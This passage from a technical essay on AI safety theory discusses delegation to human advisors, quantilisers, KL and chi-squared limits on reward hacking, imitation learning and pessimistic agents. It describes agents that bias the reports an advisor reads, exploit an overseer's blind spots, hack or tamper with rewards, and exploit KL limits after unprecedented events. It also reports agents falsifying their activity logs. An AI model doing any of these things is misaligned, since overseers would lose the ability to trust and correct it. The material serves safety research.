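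Kosoy's answer, that the agent can't build what its advisor wouldn't, is plausible for the construction as a whole, because few people would assemble a mysterious machine from scratch. But the delegation rule applies to one action at a time. Any advisor with a workshop might solder a wire or tighten a screw, so the agent may do both without asking. It can continue this way until the gadget is finished, and the first step the advisor might refuse to take is switching it on. Kosoy's answer therefore depends on how the advisor behaves in a workshop that the agent has rearranged, which is what the reader who raised the nuclear reactor example had doubted.

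A cautious enough advisor still stops the plan. If the advisor never touches a machine they can't explain, and the agent's hypotheses include this habit, the agent has to delegate the last step to the advisor, who leaves the switch alone. The same habit would prevent the agent from switching on a useful machine that the advisor doesn't understand.

Judging safety by the advisor's beliefs, as in Kosoy's DIRL result for mistaken advisors, gives no protection here, because an advisor who is sure that the object is a paperweight also believes that the switch does nothing.

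### One-sided reasons

The diary is meant to let the agent carry out complicated plans while keeping the advisor informed. The agent's explanation has to be one that the advisor might have written, so the agent can't simply write whatever would sway its reader. Kosoy describes the result as an improved version of the advisor, who acts as the real one would at their best.

The weakness she conceded to Shah, that the agent could give only the arguments in favour, can matter a great deal. Suppose an advisor writing alone in the diary would note arguments for and against the gadget equally often, and each would double or halve their odds that the gadget is safe. If they start at even odds and write ten of each, they end at even odds. An agent that writes only the ten favourable arguments moves the odds to about 1,000 to 1. Each entry passes the delegation test because the advisor might have written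 it at that point. But an advisor who chose the side of each argument by coin toss would write ten favourable arguments in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, and 20 in a row about once in a million. The delegation rule misses this because it tests each entry separately. A limit on how far the agent's overall behaviour departs from the advisor's might catch it.

Assuming that the diary has no side effects doesn't help either. This rules out harms such as ink that poisons the cat, but a misleading diary does harm through its intended effect, which is to change what its reader does next.

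Some evidence suggests that learning systems find such omissions and hints without anyone telling them to. The models that Farquhar and colleagues trained in the ordinary way hinted at an applicant's nationality and wrote correct but trivial tests. Both overseers were automated and deliberately narrow, so a person might have noticed more. A diary also has to be accurate, and when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it found that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records.

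Kosoy proposed to strengthen the diary with ideas from debate, an approach in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question in front of a human judge. Shah replied that this seemed good. If a second agent gains by exposing flaws in the first one's case, it has a reason to add missing arguments, such as the fact that the paperweight can copy itself.

Debate would still leave the advisor as judge. Hearing both sides may not be enough if the case for the gadget is short but the case against it takes a year of chemistry to follow. Instead of assuming that the advisor never approves a fatal plan, a theorem would need some condition on the advisor's judgement after reading the whole debate. Kosoy did not state one in the exchange. She called debate a research direction, so the claim that a diary with debate would protect a person from the gadget is a conjecture, unlike the theorem on catastrophe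 mitigation, which has a proof.

A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that a later version of her theory, timeline-driven delegative reinforcement learning, still requires humans to behave well in certain ways, such as giving well-calibrated estimates of the chance of success. If the agent has misled a person about the gadget, that person's estimate will be badly calibrated.

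### An overseer learned from a person

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) showed how an agent can exploit an overseer's blind spots. A person watched an agent learn three Atari games and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe, as in the blocking scheme of Abel and colleagues. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose some outcomes to treat as catastrophes. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

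| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with the network in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

With no oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so a few hours of a person's attention made a large difference. But these cases were easy to oversee, because a person could avert any of the catastrophes at the last moment and didn't need to be good at the game.

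The trouble in Road Runner came from reward hacking. An agent that dies at the right moment gets to repeat part of the first level, where it scores more points than it would on the second. An early version of the network blocked the usual way of doing this, and the agent rarely died until, after 16 million frames, it discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The network did not block this, presumably because the position looked unlike anything in its training data, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no overseer. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled training data and retrained the network, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

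The network made few errors in the first 16 million frames, but errors became common once the agent had learned to exploit one of them. The early error rate was therefore a poor guide to the later one. For the same reason, it would be unwise to use the rate of an advisor's slips on ordinary days as δ in Kosoy's theorem. An agent that gains from a particular slip has a reason to create the situation in which the advisor makes it. Unlike the Road Runner agent, Kosoy's agent delegates when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor would do, but this may not help much if none of those hypotheses describes the blind spot correctly.

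Human labour was the other obstacle. Once the agent in Pong had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one catastrophe per 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that if it had been that careful from the start, the person would have had to watch for 110 days to see the 120 examples that the network learned from. They estimate at least a year for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from. They suggest letting the person take a break until the agent comes near a danger or an unfamiliar place, which is close to delegation. But then the rule for calling the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

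*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system in which a second learning agent decides when to interrupt the robot, which correction to make and when to hand back control. According to the paper, earlier systems generally left these decisions to a human operator. RLIF, one of those earlier methods, needs less from the operator because it penalizes the robot when an intervention starts and doesn't assume that the correction is nearly optimal. The robot can therefore learn from an operator who can see that something is going wrong but doesn't know the best way to fix it.

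Both designs reduce what people have to know or do, but both still need someone who can recognise trouble. *UniIntervene++* keeps human takeover as a safety backstop, so a person still has to notice when the robot is doing something dangerous and its overseeing agent has failed to step in.

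## Limiting how far the agent departs from its advisor

In her exchange with Shah, Kosoy described a "soft" version of her theory for advisors who occasionally cause corruption. It would limit how far the agent's policy departs from the advisor's, rather than forbid corrupt states outright. If the advisor rarely causes corruption, an agent that behaves similarly enough should rarely cause it either.

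### What a limited ratio guarantees

To make "similarly enough" precise, we can compare how likely the agent and the advisor are to produce the same history, meaning a complete record of states and actions over some period. Let P(h) be the probability that the agent produces history h, and Q(h) the probability that the advisor would. Call the largest value of P(h)/Q(h) the ratio R. Its logarithm is the infinite-order Rényi divergence:

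D∞(P‖Q) = ln max_h P(h)/Q(h) = ln R.

If the agent and the advisor always behave alike, R is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the agent might do something that the advisor never would, both are infinite.

An event E, such as the sensor breaking, is a set of histories. Since P(h) is at most R·Q(h) for each of them, adding them up gives

P(E) ≤ R · Q(E).

So the agent's chance of any event is at most R times the advisor's. The designers don't have to list the bad events, because the bound covers all of them, including those nobody has thought of. The bound also limits how much harm the agent does on average. If the owner's habits add an average error of 0.001 to the sensor over a month, an agent with R = 20 adds at most 0.02 on average.

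Small differences between the agent and the advisor compound. Suppose the agent is never more than 1.01 times as likely as the advisor to take any action. Over 1,000 steps, R can reach 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If the advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the sensor in that time, the bound on the agent's chance is about 2%. After about 1,400 steps the bound passes 100% and no longer guarantees anything, and over 10,000 steps R can reach about 10⁴³. The agent's actual chance may be far lower, since R grows this fast only if, at every step, the agent is more likely than the advisor to take the action it takes.

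Designers could instead fix R for the agent's whole lifetime. With R at 100 over 10,000 steps, the ratio per step can average only about 1.0005. The agent can also concentrate its departures in a few steps. For example, it could twice choose with certainty an action that the advisor takes 10% of the time, and copy the advisor exactly on every other step.

A limit on whole histories would restrict the one-sided diary that the delegation rule allows. The advisor in that example writes ten favourable arguments in a row about once in a thousand attempts. With R at 100, the agent could do so at most about 10% of the time, and could write 20 in a row at most about once in 10,000 attempts. But the limit would also prevent useful work. The delegation rule let an agent reliably carry out a safe ten-step plan that its advisor would complete once in ten trillion attempts. With R at 100, the agent could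 complete that plan at most once in a hundred billion attempts.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, designed an agent called a quantiliser around this kind of limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. She was concerned about agents that maximise a goal that leaves something out. In an example from her abstract, which MIRI published in 2015, an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market ignores whether it causes a crash.

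A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the advisor's usual choices, ranks the actions by specified reward, and samples from the top fraction. Suppose an owner chooses each of 1,000 cleaning routines equally often, and the routine with the highest specified reward involves tipping out the bin. The owner chooses that routine 0.1% of the time, a quantiliser that samples from the top 10% chooses it 1% of the time, and a maximiser always chooses it. The quantiliser is at most ten times as likely as the owner to choose any routine, so R is 10.

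Sampling from the advisor's highest-reward actions is the best an agent can do when its designers know very little about what could go wrong. Suppose they know only that some hidden cost averages at most 1 under the advisor's behaviour. All of that cost might fall on the action whose probability the agent has raised most relative to the advisor's. To guarantee an expected cost of at most R, the agent must make no action more than R times as likely as the advisor does. Within that limit, it earns the most reward by making the best actions R times as likely, which amounts to sampling from the top 1/R of the advisor's distribution, ranked by reward.

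The hidden cost can be the error in the reward itself. Let η be the average amount by which the specified reward exceeds the intended reward under the advisor's behaviour, ignoring cases where it falls short. Then

agent's intended reward ≥ agent's specified reward − R · η.

Suppose the owner keeps the robot in the hall 90% of the time, in the dusty bedroom 9% of the time, and in the sunlit passage 1% of the time. The specified rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 1 per step. The first two are correct, but glare has corrupted the third, whose true value is 0. The robot is given only the information that, when the owner is in charge, the specified reward exceeds the true reward by at most 0.01 per step on average. For simplicity, assume the robot can divide its time among the three places in any proportion.

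| Who decides | Time in the passage | Specified reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1% | 0.532 | 0.522 |
| Quantiliser, R = 10 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The quantiliser spends the other 90% of its time in the bedroom. Its guarantee is 0.82 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.72, which is exactly what it earns. It does better than the owner without learning that the passage is corrupt, but it spends ten times as long in the passage as the owner does.

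A real robot can't divide its time freely, because it has to travel between rooms. In 2018 Kosoy extended quantilisation to finite MDPs by comparing how much time two policies spend in each state. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and let σ be the advisor's policy. Her agent chooses the policy that maximises

average specified reward − η · max_s Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

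This expression is a lower bound on the intended reward. In the worst case, all the error is in the state whose share of time the agent has increased the most, and the second term subtracts exactly the resulting loss.

Comparing the share of time spent in each state avoids the compounding problem. Over 1,000 steps, the quantilising robot in the table produces histories that its owner almost never would, yet no state's share grows more than tenfold. But Kosoy has to assume that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each state visited. The limit would therefore miss the one-sided diary unless the state recorded what the agent had already written.

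The best policy of this kind can choose actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state, though in general it has to randomise. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that such a policy can be computed exactly in polynomial time, so this form of caution is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary planning.

But the agent must know the MDP and the advisor's policy in advance. It also never enters a state that the advisor never visits, because the ratio there would be infinite. Kosoy planned to combine quantilisation with delegation, so that the agent would learn the advisor's policy as it went, but she had not proved any theorems about this combination. She expected it to remove the requirement that the advisor be sane. However, the agent's regret would then be measured only against the best policy under the penalty, and the bound would gain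 a term proportional to how often the advisor falls into traps.

### Quantilising without an advisor

Everitt and colleagues used the same idea against corrupt rewards, but without an advisor. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

Suppose at most q of the n states are corrupt. Rewards are plentiful, in the sense that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least (1−δ)n states then pass the threshold. In the worst case, q of these are corrupt and worth 0, while the rest are worth only δ. The long-run regret per step is therefore at most

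1 − δ · (1 − q/((1−δ)n)).

Raising δ makes the honest states better but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which gives

regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

The regret is at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, and at most about 0.40 if 5% are. Under the same assumptions, the two agents from the corrupt-reward paper that chose the best-looking state could have a regret close to 1.

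Choosing at random helps because a maximiser looks for high rewards, including inflated ones, so it is far more likely than chance to end up in corrupt states. Random choice wouldn't help if the corrupt states were scattered at random. The kind of randomness also matters, because an agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one will still spend nearly all its time in a corrupt state if most of its actions lead there.

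The researchers' bound becomes much weaker if the agent can't earn high rewards by staying in one place, but they thought quantilisation might still help in practice. In the boat-racing game, going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantiliser that gave up about a fifth of the observed reward could probably choose among many winning strategies.

Their 2017 experiments used a grid of 25 tiles, including one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and the rest 0.1. With four goal tiles, a standard learning algorithm averaged 0.009 in true reward over 100 runs, while a quantiliser with δ at 0.8 averaged 0.77. With one goal tile, the same quantiliser averaged only 0.05, though one with δ at 0.2 averaged 0.38. Results also varied widely between runs, as we would expect of an agent that picks a tile at random and stays there. The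 grid didn't meet the theorem's condition on plentiful rewards, and with only one goal tile, an agent has little to gain from choosing at random between it and the corrupt tile.

An agent that first visits every state would also enter every trap. An advisor's usual behaviour is a safer starting point than a uniform choice over states, because it avoids most of what people know to be dangerous.

### Rewards that correlate with the goal

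*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which corresponds to the advisor here, although the agent never asks it for help. A specified reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the intended reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less intended reward than the base policy.

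The reasoning is that designers write rewards with typical behaviour in mind. Among human drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so average speed looks like a good reward for self-driving cars that help to regulate traffic. In a simulation, cars that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Higher average speed had gone with shorter journeys only because human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps.

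This definition is narrower than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which almost any imperfect reward is hackable. It also sets a modest standard, since a robot that spends half its day recycling dust is not hacking its reward if the house still ends up cleaner than its owner would have left it.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance between two policies by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For each state and action, take the ratio of the agent's visits to the base policy's, average these ratios over the agent's visits, and subtract 1. Let r be the correlation, and let σ_R and σ_S be the standard deviations of the intended and specified rewards under the base policy. Then

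(gain in intended reward)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in specified reward)/σ_S − √((1−r²)·χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy. The proof uses the part of the specified reward that the intended reward doesn't explain. Under the base policy, with both rewards in standard units, this part averages zero and has variance 1−r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how far a change of policy can shift that average. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent must have improved on the base policy.

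For the owner who spends 1% of the time in the passage, r is about 0.50. The quantilising robot's specified reward is 2.9 standard deviations above the owner's, and its χ² is 9, which makes the theorem's square-root term 2.6. The theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.07 in intended reward, and the actual improvement is about 0.20. The maximiser's specified reward is 4.8 standard deviations above the owner's, but its square-root term is 8.6, so the theorem guarantees no improvement.

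Chatbot developers already use a limit of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a language model to maximise a reward that another model has learned from people's preferences. They also penalise the trained model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes.

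One option is to use χ² divergence instead of KL divergence, because KL uses the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's and the base policy's visit frequencies, and a logarithm grows slowly. Suppose the base policy visits a state once in a million steps, and the agent comes to spend 1% of its time there. The ratio is 10,000, which adds only about 0.09 to the KL divergence but 100 to the χ² divergence.

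The second change compares the states that the policies visit as well as the actions they choose. Suppose a robot begins in a room where it does useful work. At each step it has a 0.1% chance of moving to a second room, which it can't leave. The specified reward there is high, but the intended reward is low. With γ at 0.999, the robot spends about half its discounted time in each room. If the chance of moving rises to 0.2%, its behaviour at each step barely changes, but it now spends two-thirds of its discounted time in the second room. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in intended reward, however the designers scale them.

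They tested these ideas on five tasks. The first was the traffic simulation. In the second, an agent set pandemic lockdown rules under a reward that ignored political costs. In the third, an agent gave insulin to simulated patients under a reward that prioritized keeping insulin costs low. In the fourth, a chatbot learned from a small reward model, while a larger one stood in for the intended reward. In the fifth, a tomato-watering robot could stand in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median intended reward over five runs, where higher is better.

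| Task | Base policy | No limit | Best limit on actions | Best limit on visits | Trained on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as for actions | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

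With no limit, every agent did worse than its base policy. Limits on actions stopped the hacking but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Limits on visits did better than limits on actions in all four tasks where the two differ. The two limits are the same for the chatbot, because each conversation is one prompt and one response. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ for language models that hold longer conversations or use tools.

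These figures are probably better than a designer could achieve in practice. The researchers tried several strengths for each kind of limit and reported the one with the highest intended reward, which a designer who has only the specified reward can't measure. They found that limits on visits worked over a wider range of strengths, but the results also depended on the variant. In the traffic task, a χ² limit on states but not actions scored −2,180, barely better than the base policy. In the pandemic task, even the best limit gave up most of the improvement that the intended reward would have allowed.

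Staying close to the base policy can be too cautious to allow any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct worlds in which some policy would improve both the proxy and true rewards, but no policy makes their bound positive. An agent that maximises the bound in these worlds can still avoid hacking by copying the base policy, but then it does no better than that policy.

### Staying close to an imitation

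All these limits compare the agent with a trusted policy. But designers rarely have the advisor's policy itself, only a model trained to predict what the advisor would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such a model and still behave in ways the advisor never would.

Part of the problem is that KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose the owner never switches off the smoke alarm, but an imitation trained on the owner's behaviour gives this action a probability of 0.5%. The imitation still predicts the owner's behaviour almost perfectly, which is the kind of closeness training can ensure, and the owner's divergence from it is only 0.005. An agent that also switches off the alarm 0.5% of the time matches the imitation exactly, but its divergence from the owner is infinite because the owner never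 takes that action.

Limiting the largest ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the imitation's has the same weakness. The agent's ratio to the advisor is at most its ratio to the imitation times the imitation's ratio to the advisor. That second ratio is infinite here, because the imitation gives some probability to actions the advisor would never take. Training penalises this error far less than it penalises failing to expect what the advisor does.

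The more serious problem comes from situations that are new to the imitation. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable account of the advisor, weighted by a simplicity prior that halves with each extra bit. For any account of the advisor, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event E, such as the first snowfall, and then predicts that the advisor will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. The second account is longer by about

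Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d bits.

K(U) and K(E) are the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the reward and recognise the event, respectively. K(c) is the length of the shortest program for c, a number that combines a target score with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d is small and covers the planning code.

Until it snows, the two accounts predict the same behaviour, so data from before then cannot favour either one. When it snows, the imitator must assign a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to the advisor pursuing maximal reward. An agent that pursues maximal reward from then on therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits over the rest of its life. This bound holds however careful the real advisor is.

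If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator gives this behaviour a probability of about one in a million. If the designers let the agent depart from the imitator by an average of 0.01 bits per step, the total allowance reaches 20 bits after 2,000 steps. That is enough for the agent to switch permanently to pursuing maximal reward, and it only has to behave normally until something simple and new happens.

More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the imitator sees more, the complexity of the simplest event it hasn't yet seen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with that of your second month of life. Makers of self-driving cars have met a practical version of the problem, since new road conditions keep appearing even in enormous datasets.

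The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the limit. The policy is dangerous only if the agent is capable enough to find it and getting near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward channel. Cohen and colleagues think this is fairly plausible for an advanced agent acting in the real world. It is less plausible for a cleaning robot whose most harmful option is to dump dust and collect it again.

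They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. The model tended not to rule out simple behaviour, and an agent trained to stay close to it exploited this. The resulting behaviour was bad but not catastrophic. The test supports the claim about imitators in new situations but doesn't establish that the most highly rewarded behaviour in realistic tasks is simple.

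Limiting the largest ratio of the agent's probabilities to the imitator's gives a stronger guarantee than limiting KL. Suppose the imitator gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million. If the ratio may not exceed 100, the agent can cause the catastrophe with a probability of at most one in 10,000. The corresponding KL limit, ln 100, allows a probability of about 38%, because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio and the agent behaves normally the rest of the time. Total variation distance is even weaker because it depends on differences between probabilities. A limit of 1% would let the agent do something 1% of the time that the advisor would never do, even if the imitation were perfect.

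A limit on the ratio is therefore much safer, but it caps the agent's risk at a multiple of the imitator's risk, not the advisor's. At each new event, the imitator could wrongly predict something the advisor wouldn't do. If the imitator's risk of causing a catastrophe adds up to 1% over the agent's life, a limit of 100 guarantees nothing, even if the advisor would never cause one. The designers can't measure this risk by watching the advisor, because it arises in situations the advisor hasn't yet met.

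Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem still holds when the base policy is an imitation of the advisor, but it guarantees only that the agent does better than the imitation. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards also has to hold over everything the imitation would do, including its mistakes, so designers may estimate it wrongly if they use the advisor's own behaviour.

An agent that is unsure whether its advisor would take an action can delegate the decision instead of treating the action as permitted. On one account, the owner carries on as usual when it snows, and on the other, they pursue maximal reward. The imitator mixes the two predictions. Kosoy's agent would discard the second account as too improbable or, if it kept both, hand the decision to the owner whenever it planned to do something the first account rules out. Cohen and colleagues likewise propose replacing the imitator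 with one that asks for help when it is uncertain, so that the agent avoids anything its advisor *might* not do.

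## Guarantees from pessimism and from asking in unfamiliar situations

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks an advisor for help when it is uncertain. It never sees a reward, and it asks less and less often. It also learns in a world that never resets, whereas earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the learner could start over after a failure.

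### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The imitator starts with a list of models of the advisor, whom the paper calls the "demonstrator". The list may be infinite. Each model gives the probability of every action after every possible history. The imitator updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the advisor chose when asked. At each step, it does the following:

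1. It ranks the models from most to least likely. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives. It takes the action by itself with that probability.
3. If the kept models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability θ, it asks the advisor to choose.

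Suppose a robot in the hall has two equally likely models of its owner. In the first, the owner never drives it behind the stove, and in the second, the owner drives it there 5% of the time. At each step, the robot stays in the hall without asking with probability 0.95 and asks the owner with probability 0.05. It never drives behind the stove on its own. If the first model is correct and α is 0.01, the robot drops the second model after asking 90 times, which takes about 1,800 steps.

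The same rule helps after the first snowfall, when two models of the advisor that had always agreed begin to make different predictions. An imitator that has kept both models acts on its own only to the extent that both allow, and otherwise asks the advisor.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated travel agency, where the advisor chose restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the advisor. Each run had 32,768 steps, and clients made requests in about 12,300 of them. The imitator asked the advisor an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. The simulation was easy in one respect, because the true model of the advisor was among those the imitator considered.

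The paper also limits how often the imitator asks. If w is the starting probability of the true model and |A| the number of actions, then

E[sum of θ³ over all steps] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Since the sum is finite, the agent asks less often over time, though it may never stop. The limit is very loose. For the travel agency, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ when all models start out equally likely.

The imitator keeps the true model forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The designers want α far below w, but a smaller α raises the limit on how much the imitator asks. They also have to guess w, and the paper gives no general advice on how.

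### A trap with a probability of one in a billion

In Kosoy's view, DRL already used the method of asking the advisor when plausible models disagree. Cohen asked her whether her algorithm put any limit on the agent's chance of entering a trap that the advisor enters with probability 10⁻⁹.

She confirmed that it did not, because her 2019 proof assumes that the advisor's probability of an unsafe action is exactly zero. Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner accidentally sends it towards the stairs once in a billion steps. Moving towards the stairs then counts as something the owner might do. If the robot draws a hypothesis that puts the bedroom on that side, it may drive down the stairs without asking.

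Kosoy said that she could easily extend the result to advisors whose unsafe actions are much rarer than their best ones. DIRL already allows a tiny chance of unsafe actions. But Cohen wanted to limit the ratio of the agent's chance of entering a trap to the advisor's, without the designers having to know either chance. Kosoy replied that her bounds require such knowledge. Designers without it could tie the settings to the discount factor, but they would then know only that regret eventually vanishes. She said the difference arises because an imitator only has to reproduce its advisor, while her agents have to do nearly as well as possible, even though their advisor does not.

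At each step, the imitator's rule limits how much more likely it is than the advisor to take any given action. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it is no more likely than the advisor to take that action by itself. Asking adds at most θ times the advisor's probability, so the total is at most (1 + θ) times the advisor's, and never more than double. If the advisor has a 10⁻⁹ chance of entering the trap at every step, the chance over a million steps is about 0.1% for the advisor and at most 0.2% for the imitator.

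We also have to add the chance that the imitator drops the true model. With w at 0.5 and α at 0.005, that chance may be as high as 1%, which is larger than the risk from the trap. Cutting the chance of dropping the true model to 0.1% requires an α ten times smaller, which makes the limit on how much the imitator asks a thousand times larger.

Harms that build up over many steps are harder to rule out, because the factors of 1 + θ multiply. The paper's last theorem covers any event over t steps if the imitator keeps the true model. Cohen and colleagues argue that a rise in an event's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1% should worry us far more than one from 1% to 2%, because people already keep truly devastating events rare. Their theorem ensures that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but with two actions and the settings above, the bound over 1,000 steps is informative only for events that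 the advisor would cause with a probability below about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰⁰.

The theorem also assumes that the world and the advisor respond the same way regardless of who took the earlier actions. This assumption fails if an owner lights the boiler because they don't know that the robot has removed the safety valve.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The imitator borrows its caution from an earlier agent that does see a reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with two lists, one of possible worlds and one of possible advisors. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At each step, the agent proceeds as follows:

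1. It collects the most likely worlds until their combined probability exceeds β.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case score across these worlds.
3. It draws one world and one advisor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what that advisor would score in that world.
4. It delegates if this score exceeds its own worst-case score by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case score is 0. Otherwise, it follows its policy.

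The true world must be on the first list, which may contain every computable world. The only condition on the advisor is that their policy is on the second list, so they need not be sane in Kosoy's sense. The rewards the agent receives must also stay above some positive minimum, so that the worst-case score is 0 only a finite number of times.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually scores at least as well as the advisor's, and that the probability of delegating to the advisor falls to zero. They give no rate of convergence for either result, and they know of no finite performance bound for agents in worlds this general.

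The agent can also outperform its advisor. In one example, the advisor tosses a fair coin to pick heads or tails, where heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, no matter how high β is. But this comparison measures performance by the specified reward, so the agent would favour heads even if the extra ½ came from a faulty sensor.

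### Events without precedent

The paper's main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event here is a set of histories, each ending with an action, such as every history in which the robot has just tipped out its bin for the first time. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a twin that matches it exactly until event E happens and then pays 0 forever. Write w(μ_E) for the starting probability of the twin. Then

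P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1−β)/w(μ_E).

The proof relies on the two worlds making identical predictions until E happens. Evidence from before then can't change their relative odds, so the twin stays plausible as long as the true world does. If β is high enough, the agent has to include the twin in its worst-case planning. Any action that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case score of 0, so the agent chooses something else or delegates.

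In Kosoy's approach, the designers replace each corrupt state in their hypotheses with a dead end. A sufficiently rich list of worlds already includes, for every event simple enough to compute, a world where that event leads to a dead end. The designers then don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

They need extreme pessimism to achieve this. Suppose the agent has watched its advisor long enough to be almost certain of the true world, and E takes 20 bits to describe. Under a simplicity prior, the twin is about a million times less likely than the true world. Keeping the failure bound at 1% then requires a β of about 0.99999999, and every ten further bits add about three more nines.

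No single β below 1 covers all events. If one did, the agent could hardly act alone, because almost everything a robot does is unprecedented under some description, such as cleaning the third stair at 4.17 on a Tuesday. The theorem is therefore useful only if disasters are simpler to describe than the harmless new things the agent needs to do.

### Does reward tampering count as unprecedented?

If the owner has never tipped out the bin and β is high enough, the robot will probably not be the first to do it, even though the sensor would give a high reward for collecting the same dust again. The same goes for driving behind the stove. The theorem doesn't require the agent to know that heat breaks the sensor, or the owner to explain why they stay away.

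A single harmless precedent can remove this protection. Suppose the owner once tips the bin out into a dustbin and the rewards continue. This rules out the twin world for the event "the bin has been tipped". The event "the bin has been tipped onto the carpet" is still unprecedented, but it takes longer to describe, so preventing it requires a higher β. A β chosen for the simpler event may be too low.

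The theorem gives no protection against corruption that the advisor regularly encounters. If the owner spends 1% of the time in the sunlit passage, the theorem doesn't limit how much more time the robot may spend there. A quantiliser with R = 10 would spend at most 10% of its time there.

Delayed tampering is also harder to cover. The theorem rules out actions that cause E at once, but a robot might leave a heater running that will ruin its sensor next week. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post on the agent, points out that taking an action that will probably cause E later is itself an event. But recognising such an event may take far more computation than recognising E, and the theorem covers only events within the computing limits that the designers chose for the list of worlds.

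The delegation rule applies to one action at a time, so it lets an agent assemble Shah's paperclip gadget screw by screw. An event E can depend on the whole history, so a pessimistic agent may refuse to turn the last screw even though the advisor has turned thousands of others. But the guarantee makes an exception for actions the advisor chooses, and a deceived advisor might turn that screw. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent probably has nothing to gain from the advisor doing so, since its worst-case score after E is 0 whoever caused it. The agent could still unintentionally hand the advisor a dangerous choice.

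They also make an informal argument about reward tampering. Suppose people in Oxford type the agent's rewards into a computer. One hypothesis is that the reward measures how satisfied these people are, and another is that it measures which keys someone presses. Both fit everything the agent has seen. Suppose also that ordinary work is worth 0.8 under either hypothesis, while seizing the keyboard is worth 1 if the reward measures key presses and 0.1 if it measures satisfaction.

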